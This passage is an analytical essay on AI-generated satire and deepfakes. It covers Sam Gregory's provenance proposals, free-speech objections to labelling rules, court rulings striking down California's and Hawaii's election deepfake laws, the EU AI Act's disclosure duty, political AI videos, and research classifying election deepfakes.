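Gregory also wanted the record to leave out the maker's identity. At the hearing, Representative William Timmons had suggested requiring AI-made videos to carry an IP address, a location and a time stamp, and making it illegal to create them without this information. Another member, Eric Burlison, then asked how to authenticate media without building a surveillance state. According to Miller's *Transcript* (2023), Gregory replied that viewers might need to know that an AI tool had altered a video, but not that "a political satirist made this piece of media".

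A satirist under an authoritarian government might make a deepfake of the president confessing to election fraud. Under Timmons's proposal, the file would contain her IP address and location, and any police officer with a copy could start looking for her. Gregory's proposal would have the file show that software had replaced a face and generated a voice, without including any information about her. Anyone who checked could learn that the confession was fake, and she would not have to put a warning across the picture. She would still not be fully anonymous, since the platform might hold her email address and login records. Gregory also asked Congress for data privacy legislation, but an American law would not help her much against her own government.

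Gregory also insisted that a label should not be "a synonym of deception, misinformation or falsehood". He argued that most people who use AI mean no harm and, citing *Just Joking!*, that satire made with it is protected speech. He was equally worried that viewers might treat a provenance record as proof of honesty, and so trust a state television channel that uses the system over a citizen journalist who avoids it for safety. He therefore wanted provenance to be always optional for media made without AI, and thought a legal duty to disclose AI use could be right only in very specific cases.

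Finally, he wanted a "pipeline of responsibility" running from the developers of AI models through toolmakers and creators to the platforms, so that viewers do not have to spot fakes alone. The video generator Sora 2, which OpenAI released with a social app in 2025, showed how easily this can fail. In *Straight to Video*, an episode of the podcast Computer Says Maybe, Gregory said that OpenAI had attached C2PA records to the videos very consistently. But most apps did not display the records, and the Sora videos he saw on TikTok no longer had them. Often someone had deliberately removed the visible watermark as well.

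### What the record leaves out

Even a perfect pipeline, like a deepfake detector, would not show a platform why someone made a video. If a propagandist made the same fake confession to swing an election, the record would list the same replaced face and generated voice. Gregory told Congress that provenance "does not prove truth", and Hypha's *Who took this photo?* adds that it does not solve "the intent problem". A genuine photograph with a false accusation in the caption would pass every technical check.

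A missing record is also weak evidence, because a propagandist may have removed it to fool people, a satirist may have removed it out of fear, or a platform may have dropped it automatically.

On the podcast, Gregory said viewers could decide for themselves whether a video was funny, deceptive, malicious or satirical once they knew how much of it was AI. That is sensible for someone scrolling through a feed, but less helpful to a moderator who has to keep or remove the video. The moderator may be able to tell from the record whether the maker disclosed the use of AI, which is part of the satire defence, but not whether the maker was joking. The testimony therefore offers a consistent approach to disclosure, but someone still has to judge malice.

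### From 99% malicious to 99% harmless

In the interview with DW, Gregory said he thought that "99% of the usage of these are malicious", but in 2023 he told Congress that the "vast majority" of synthetic media involved no malice. According to Digital Watch, he said at the AI for Good Summit in July 2025 that he expected provenance to show, 99% of the time, that people need not care whether something was made with AI.

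His remedy depends on the later view. Treating an AI label as a warning would be reasonable if nearly all synthetic media were malicious, but if only one item in a hundred is malicious, the warning is wrong for the other 99.

In 2020 the best-known count of deepfakes was still Deeptrace's, and almost everything in it was pornography. By November 2023 Google and Microsoft had put image generators into their search engines, and Gregory cited an estimate in his testimony that people had made more than 11 billion images with models from three open-source repositories. A million abusive images would be less than 0.01% of that total, so the number of malicious fakes could rise every year while their share of all generated images fell sharply.

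Definitions probably matter too. Gregory used "synthetic media" broadly, to include the apps he told DW he enjoyed playing with. The 99% figure is plausible for deepfake videos on the open web but hard to believe for all synthetic media, and it is unclear which he meant by "these".

It is also possible that DW, which edited and condensed the interview, dropped a "non-" before "malicious". Gregory went on to say that "the malicious part" can be highly damaging, an unlikely phrase if that part were 99% of the whole. Just before, he had warned that malicious uses would outweigh positive ones unless people found structured ways to respond, which would make little sense if malicious uses already outnumbered positive ones by 99 to one. Nothing confirms the error, though, and none of his three statements is based on a count of all synthetic media.

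By late 2025, harmless videos worried him too. He complained on the podcast that the Sora app had made falsifying events seem normal, as "a humorous act that you do in your app". He feared that people would give up trying to work out what was real, which bothered him much more than the occasional deepfake fooling people. In a column for *Documentary* magazine, anlen and Cizek likewise wrote that Sora 2 was bringing a "collapse between irony and information" into the mainstream.

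The argument here is that a million honest jokes could together do damage even if no single joker had done anything wrong, whereas the 2021 argument was about malice posing as humour. Gregory would put the duties on companies rather than on the people making jokes. In *Sora is here. The window to save visual truth is closing*, he asked for stronger legal protection of people's likenesses that would "preserve satire and parody while requiring consent for commercial use".

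### Is existing law enough?

American free-speech advocates doubt that new rules can protect satire. *Deepfakes, democracy, and the perils of regulating new communications technologies*, by the free-speech group FIRE and last updated in October 2024, argues that laws against fraud and defamation already cover the real harms. Those laws require proof of a particular kind of harm. Many deepfake laws instead target a tool, in terms vague enough to cover parody, and people who fear prosecution will not share their jokes. FIRE also objects to compulsory labels. A campaign that used AI to generate a cornfield for an advertisement might have to label it, and viewers might then distrust an honest message.

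David Inserra of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made much the same case to Arizona legislators. He pointed out that fake photographs annoyed President Taft so much in 1911 that a senator proposed a law against them, but that people learned to live with altered photographs. He accepted that a state could clarify that its existing laws apply to AI.

Gregory shares some of FIRE's concerns. The only new prohibitions he asked Congress for in 2023 concerned sexual images, including images of child abuse, and he too feared that labels would cast suspicion on harmless work. They disagree over whether toolmakers and platforms should have to carry provenance records. The best reply to FIRE is that a defamation suit comes after the damage, and that the victim has to find the maker and pay a lawyer, which is easier for a president than for a village activist. A provenance record in the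 file could help viewers before they share the video, without interrupting the joke.

David Doermann, a computer scientist who testified beside Gregory, warned that people with bad intentions would ignore a duty to disclose. Rules for machines could also end up burdening people, a danger Branum (2026) raises in *If AI Outputs Aren’t Speech, Who Has to Prove They’re Human?* about proposals to deny AI output free-speech protection. Gregory partly guards against this by insisting that provenance stay optional for work made without AI. FIRE's objection is convincing against vague bans and blanket labels, but much less convincing against a machine-readable record that does not identify anyone.

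### Harm without deception

In 2018 somebody made a pornographic deepfake of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub in retaliation for her outspoken work. It brought her a torrent of sexual abuse and rape threats even though few people believed it, so a perfect label marking it as fake would have changed very little for her. Mahr (2026) uses the case in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power* to argue that the central wrong in such videos is the lack of consent.

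Rini and Cohen (2022), in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, call this kind of abuse "virtual domination" and describe a second harm that also needs no deception. They retell a legend, almost certainly untrue, in which Lyndon Johnson wants to spread a rumour that his opponent has sex with pigs. An aide objects that nobody will believe it. Johnson knows that, but he wants to make the man deny it. Rini and Cohen argue that a deepfake can also force its target to issue a denial, and that having to do so is itself a harm.

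These arguments show that deception doesn't work as a general dividing line, and Gregory had largely accepted this by 2023. He told the subcommittee that with sexual deepfakes, whether the content is real or fake is "often beside the point", so provenance and detection matter less and victims need other remedies. Deception therefore remains his main test only for political deepfakes.

Forced denials are harder to fit into Gregory's case, because satirists often embarrass politicians into answering them. Rini and Cohen count pressure to speak as a harm only when it is illegitimate. That seems right, but it requires someone to decide when satire is legitimate.

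### Power and the human rights test

The contrast between weak and powerful does not settle that by itself. Sometimes it is obvious who has the power, as when the White House posted an altered image of the civil rights lawyer Nekima Levy Armstrong in tears after her arrest (Fortune, 2026). But Ayyub was a well-known journalist and was still vulnerable to a mob, and a satirist can have more followers than the mayor he mocks. A platform that tried to rank every maker and target by power would get many cases wrong.

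It can treat power as one consideration among several, and human rights law offers a way to do so. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty of 1966, a government that restricts speech has to satisfy four conditions:

- **Legality:** the law is clear enough for people to know what it forbids.
- **Legitimate aim:** the restriction serves a purpose the treaty allows, such as protecting other people's rights or reputations, national security or public order.
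- **Necessity:** the government could not achieve that purpose without restricting speech.
- **Proportionality:** the restriction is the mildest that works, and its cost to speech is not excessive.

American courts use a similar test, strict scrutiny, for most laws that restrict speech because of its content. The treaty binds governments, not companies, but Facebook's Oversight Board, on which two of the Deepfakery speakers sat, draws on the same standards.

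Miller records that at the 2023 hearing, Representative Gerald Connolly gave the example of a caricaturist who uses AI to show a politician as the emperor with no clothes, naked except for a crown. A law might order platforms to delete every AI-generated nude image of a real person who did not consent. Such a law would be reasonably clear, and protecting people's privacy and dignity is a legitimate aim, but deleting the caricature is not necessary for that aim. Hardly anyone will think the politician really walked about like that, and the injury is mostly ridicule, which people in public office have to tolerate more than others do. Deletion would also be disproportionate, because it would remove the whole criticism. The law therefore needs an exception for caricature.

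Connolly then imagined someone putting the same politician into pornography that was clearly not a caricature. A label would do little good because the image would cause harm even if nobody believed it was real, and deleting it would barely harm political debate. The restriction therefore passes the test, and it would pass even more easily for the New Jersey schoolgirls whose classmates had made AI pornography of them.

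The test is less decisive if the leader shown naked is a woman. Spencer Overton, a law professor at the hearing, thought that sexual deepfakes of women in politics were a problem even when they were satire, because people use such images to drive women out of public life. A moderator would have to judge whether the nakedness serves the criticism or merely humiliates the woman, and two careful moderators could disagree.

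## The satire defence tested by politicians, courts and research, 2024 to 2026

### The Harris video and its missing label

On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls, an American YouTuber known as Mr Reagan, posted a spoof advertisement for Vice President Kamala Harris, who was running for president. He combined footage from one of her real campaign videos with an AI imitation of her voice, which called her "the ultimate diversity hire" and a "deep state puppet". He put the word "parody" in the title on X, YouTube and Rumble, according to a court brief from Alliance Defending Freedom (2026), a conservative legal group on his side in the later lawsuit.

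Elon Musk, the owner of X, reposted the video that day without the label. Axios' *Deepfakes' parody loophole* reports that he called it "amazing" and added a laughing emoji. Musk had 190 million followers and had recently endorsed Harris's opponent, Donald Trump. When Axios wrote about the repost, the post had about 130 million views and no Community Note, a warning that X attaches to posts that may mislead. Users had already complained that it seemed to break X's rules on manipulated media.

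Kohls disclosed the joke only in the title, so Musk could drop the label without editing the video. The only remaining clue was the script. Few politicians would call themselves a diversity hire, so many viewers must have got the joke at once, but nobody measured how many. The figure of 130 million views includes views by people who got the joke.

Two days later California governor Gavin Newsom posted a screenshot of a news story about the repost, wrote that it should be illegal and promised to sign a law within weeks. Musk replied that "Parody is legal in America". Musk's reply fits the video that Kohls had labelled, but Newsom was objecting to the unlabelled repost. By March 2026 the clip on YouTube carried both the word "parody" and the notice "altered or synthetic content", according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*.

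### California's two laws

Newsom signed two laws on 17 September 2024. One, AB 2839, banned people from distributing election material with digitally altered media that showed a candidate doing or saying something they did not do or say. The ban applied if a reasonable person would take the media for an authentic record and it was likely to damage the candidate's reputation or chances. Satire was lawful only if it carried a notice containing the words "manipulated for purposes of satire or parody". AB 730, the 2019 law, does not require such a notice for satire. Kohls's lawyers write in *Kohls v. Bonta*, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's history of the case, that legislators coordinated with Newsom's office to replace an outright exemption for satire with the notice requirement.

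AB 2839 let anyone who received a forbidden video seek damages, even from a person who had only reposted it. This was the part of the law most relevant to the Harris video, because the label disappeared in a repost.

AB 2655 required platforms with at least a million users in California to let residents report deceptive election media and to answer each report within 36 hours. In the 120 days before an election, platforms had to remove anything that broke the rules within 72 hours. At other times they had to label it. This law exempted satire without requiring it to carry a notice, but did not define satire. Truth Social, where Trump posts AI videos, had too few Californian users for the law to apply.

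Rumble, a video site that challenged AB 2655, said its moderators would have had to find out what at least 866 candidates had really said, and then decide which of the fakes were jokes. Its users upload about 12,000 hours of video a day, and its staff review videos by eye. The site expected to remove anything doubtful, because people could sue it for leaving up too much but not for taking down too much.

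### "Would kill the joke"

Kohls sued minutes after Newsom signed the laws. The satirical news site The Babylon Bee later joined the case, as did Kelly Chang Rickert, a lawyer who had wanted to post AI images of police arresting Trump. In October 2024 Judge John Mendez of the federal district court in Sacramento suspended AB 2839 while the case continued. Newsom's spokesperson Izzy Gardon responded that satire "remains alive and well in California — even for those who miss the punchline", Fortune (2024) reported.

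Mendez issued his final ruling against AB 2839 on 29 August 2025, in *Kohls v. Bonta* in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. He applied strict scrutiny and accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, mentioning the 2024 robocalls in which a voice like President Biden's urged people in New Hampshire not to vote. But he found that California could protect elections with less damage to speech by enforcing its existing defamation and privacy laws, banning only lies about when and where to vote, limiting lawsuits to candidates who had suffered harm, or paying for education. He also objected that the law punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not flattering ones.

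California argued that the satirists had nothing to fear, since parody does not pretend to be an authentic record. This was hard to reconcile with its earlier statement that a voter could have thought the Harris video was real. At a hearing, the state's lawyer would not say whether AB 2839 covered the video. The answer was damaging because Newsom had promised a law in response to that video, and Mendez treated it as a sign that the law was too vague to follow.

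Mendez then turned to the compulsory notice, which had to be in letters so large that it would often have filled the screen. He wrote that "a mandatory disclaimer for parody or satire would kill the joke". California suggested dropping the rule on letter size. Mendez refused, because the remaining rule would have required labels on satire but not on media made to deceive. That objection works only if the ban on deceptive media also falls, as it did, because a state has no need to label media it forbids.

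Artists had disagreed about this since Stephanie Lepp and Bill Posters discussed it in 2020, and Mendez cited no evidence about audiences. The Harris video is weak evidence either way. Kohls's followers saw the label and could still enjoy the joke, but the post with 130 million views had no label. The legal argument does not depend on such evidence because it is about who chooses a satirist's words, and it leaves makers free to add their own labels.

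To support his preferred remedy, Mendez relied on an expert who described Community Notes as a solution that already works at scale. But when Axios looked at Musk's repost, X had attached no note to it.

The order protects only Kohls, Rickert and The Babylon Bee, so California could still try to use AB 2839 against another satirist, although it would face the same arguments. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reported that Mendez ruled against AB 2655 separately on 5 August 2025. He held that Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms, overrides it. Removing and labelling posts are publishing decisions, so a state can't punish a platform for making them differently from what the state wants.

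California appealed the AB 2655 ruling that September. In January 2026 it asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to restore the law, and its opponents responded in March. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's history of the case lists no decision. California has promised not to enforce AB 2655 against platforms during the appeal. If California wins, that promise ends, and the satirists can pursue the free-speech claims that Mendez did not have to decide.

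### Hawaii and Minnesota

A judge in Hawaii took the same view of labels on 30 January 2026, three days before the state's Act 191 was due to take effect again for the election year. The Act made it a crime to distribute a realistic digital fake in an election advertisement, in reckless disregard of the risk that it would harm a candidate or change votes. It did not exempt satire, and makers could avoid the ban only by adding a disclaimer. In a video, the disclaimer had to stay on screen throughout, in letters as large as any others shown. Audio needed a spoken warning at the beginning and the end. The judge quoted Mendez's sentence about killing the joke and struck down the Act in the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Hawaii's expert had agreed that teaching people about media helps them spot deepfakes, and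 objected mainly that it would take more resources than a ban.

One of the plaintiffs, Dawn O'Brien, wanted to post an AI image of Governor Josh Green holding a sign that read "Satire and parody require labels". Hardly anyone would take that for a real photograph. She also planned to post an AI image of Trump endorsing Green, a Democrat, and accepted that her posts might persuade people not to vote for him. A voter who didn't know O'Brien could easily mistake the second image for news. The ruling allows her to post both without a disclaimer, and leaves Green to correct the record or sue for defamation.

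Minnesota's law is still in force. According to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*, the law makes it a crime to share a deepfake within 90 days of an election, knowing that it is one and intending to harm a candidate or influence the result. Musk's company X argued there too that Section 230 overrides the state's law. It lost that argument, but its free-speech claim remained. On 9 February 2026 another federal appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, refused to suspend the law for Mary Franson, a state legislator who had sued together with Kohls. One reason, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026), was that she had waited 16 months to ask. The refusal did not decide whether the law is constitutional. More than half of the states have laws on election deepfakes, according to a count by the campaign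 group Public Citizen reported in The Washington Times (2026), so the rulings in California and Hawaii settle little for satirists elsewhere.

### A gentler label in Europe

The European Union also requires a label on satirical deepfakes, but a less intrusive one. Article 50 of its AI Act, passed in 2024, requires people who use AI to make a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial. If the deepfake is part of an "evidently" artistic, satirical or fictional work, the disclosure must not hamper the audience's enjoyment. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty, which does not cover people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes.

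A small watermark or a line in the credits might be enough, so the notice wouldn't have to fill the screen. But a satirist whose joke is subtle can't be sure that a regulator will find the satire evident. The duty falls on the person who uses the AI system, so someone who reposts a video, as Musk did, would probably not have to keep the label.

### When the joke comes from the president

In October 2025 Trump posted an AI video of himself dumping brown sludge on people protesting against him under the slogan "No Kings". House Speaker Mike Johnson defended the video, telling reporters that Trump was "using satire to make a point" and was "not calling for the murder of his political opponents", according to Axios' *Trump's AI memes testing limits between satire and misinformation*. Vice President JD Vance also defended Trump's AI videos that month.

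Their case is good on deception. Viewers don't need a watermark to know that the president did not do this, and satirists have always used exaggeration to express contempt. But the critics mostly objected to other things. Many had called an earlier video racist because it gave Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, a sombrero and a huge moustache. The singer Kenny Loggins complained that the sludge video used his song "Danger Zone" without permission. The fact that viewers can tell the video is fake doesn't answer either complaint. Sam Gregory had called satire a weapon of the weak, but in the sludge video the head of a government was mocking citizens who protested against him. Johnson's defence fits well with the description in *Just Joking!* of people using comedy as both sword and shield.

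Some Republican videos were less obviously absurd. Trump posted a fake video of Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, saying that "nobody likes Democrats anymore". The Republican senators' campaign committee then made a deepfake of Schumer saying that "every day gets better" for Democrats during a government shutdown. Schumer had said those words, but the footage was synthetic. The Bourdain documentary had similarly used a synthetic voice to read a genuine email. The committee added a tiny AI watermark in the corner of its video.

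The altered picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong crying after her arrest, which the White House posted in January 2026, is much harder to defend as satire. The tears were invented, and they humiliate her. Even if officials meant the picture as a joke, nothing in it is exaggerated, so someone who took it for a news photograph would have had no way to know.

Satirists have also mocked Trump without misleading anyone. In 2020 the comedian Sarah Cooper became popular by lip-syncing to recordings of him. The words were his, and nobody could mistake her for him. Newsom has used an AI fake to ridicule Trump's ballroom renovation. The fake was plainly unrealistic, so it was consistent with his 2024 laws, which covered only media that could pass as authentic.

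### How many political deepfakes try to deceive?

Researchers at Purdue University and the University of Zurich have sorted such cases more systematically. In the working paper described by Tech Policy Press, they classified 70 deepfakes from the 2024 US presidential election, taken from Purdue's Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, by whether each was realistic and whether it showed its subject in a good or bad light. The examples below are the researchers' own, and some date from 2025.

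| Type | Realistic | Portrayal | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkfake | Yes | Hostile | 11.6% | Andrew Cuomo's campaign smearing Zohran Mamdani, his rival for mayor of New York |
| Glowfake | Yes | Favourable | 10.1% | Cuomo appearing to do different jobs around the city |
| Foefake | No | Hostile | 34.8% | An opponent as Darth Vader |
| Fanfake | No | Favourable | 43.5% | Trump as Superman |

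The percentages work out at 8, 7, 24 and 30 cases, which total 69, so the researchers seem to have left one unclassified. They also found that people were no more likely to make darkfakes with new AI tools than with older editing methods.

These figures support Gregory's later view that most synthetic media is harmless, at least in terms of deception. They fit the contrast between satire and deception less well, because only the foefakes, about a third of the sample, look like satire of an opponent. The largest group is fan art, such as pictures that used P'Nut, a pet squirrel put down by officials, to rally support for Trump. Such a picture can win Trump some goodwill even if nobody believes it, and it is neither a deception nor much of a criticism. *Just Joking!* mentions people who use deepfakes to glorify the powerful, but most of its questions are about other things.

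The table also helps explain Mendez's complaint about flattering fakes. AB 2839 would not have covered a realistic video of a candidate giving a rousing speech that never happened, even though such a video could mislead voters as much as a smear.

The sample may miss the most convincing deepfakes, because someone has to notice a deepfake before it can enter a database. The researchers also counted items rather than viewers, and a single darkfake could reach more people than all thirty fanfakes. Much also depends on the coding. A researcher could defend calling the Harris video either realistic or unrealistic, because its footage was real and its voice lifelike, but its script was ridiculous.

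Much less is known about how deepfakes affect voters. Christopher Lucas, an expert for Rumble and the satirists in California, reported that studies comparing deepfakes with false text find only small or statistically insignificant differences in their effects on beliefs, attitudes and trust. California's expert thought deepfakes could confuse people into not voting, but conceded that research on their effects was limited. If Lucas is right, deepfakes may still do harm, but false text could do about as much.

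### Satire without a shared reality

After OpenAI released Sora 2 in September 2025, Katerina Cizek returned to the subject of *Just Joking!* in a column with anlen, *How Sora 2 Mainstreams the Collapse Between Irony and Information*. The report had raised the concern that automated moderation would remove satire. In the column, Cizek and anlen worry that satire will stop working even if platforms leave it alone. They argue that satire depends on shared context: "we knew what was real, so we could laugh at what ...". Sora 2 could make lifelike scenes of up to 25 seconds, with consistent characters and plausible physics, so anyone could produce convincing footage of events that never happened.

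Their best example began with a real video, which went viral, of a person in a Pikachu costume running past riot police at a protest in Turkey in March 2025. People quickly made AI versions in which Pikachu waved a flag or marched with Batman and the Joker. Bruno Sartori had relied on absurdity to show viewers that his Bolsonaro videos were jokes. A viewer who treated absurdity as the sign of a joke in Turkey would have dismissed real footage of a protest. That would also help any government that wants people to ignore such footage.

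Still, as anlen and Cizek acknowledge, people quickly identified the Pikachu fakes, which suggests that the shared sense of reality had not dissolved by then. In their column, they call for disclosure rules, provenance records that survive across platforms, and nuanced protection of people's likenesses. They don't measure how often viewers now mistake satire for news or news for satire. The Purdue sample can't show this either, because every deepfake in it predates Sora 2.
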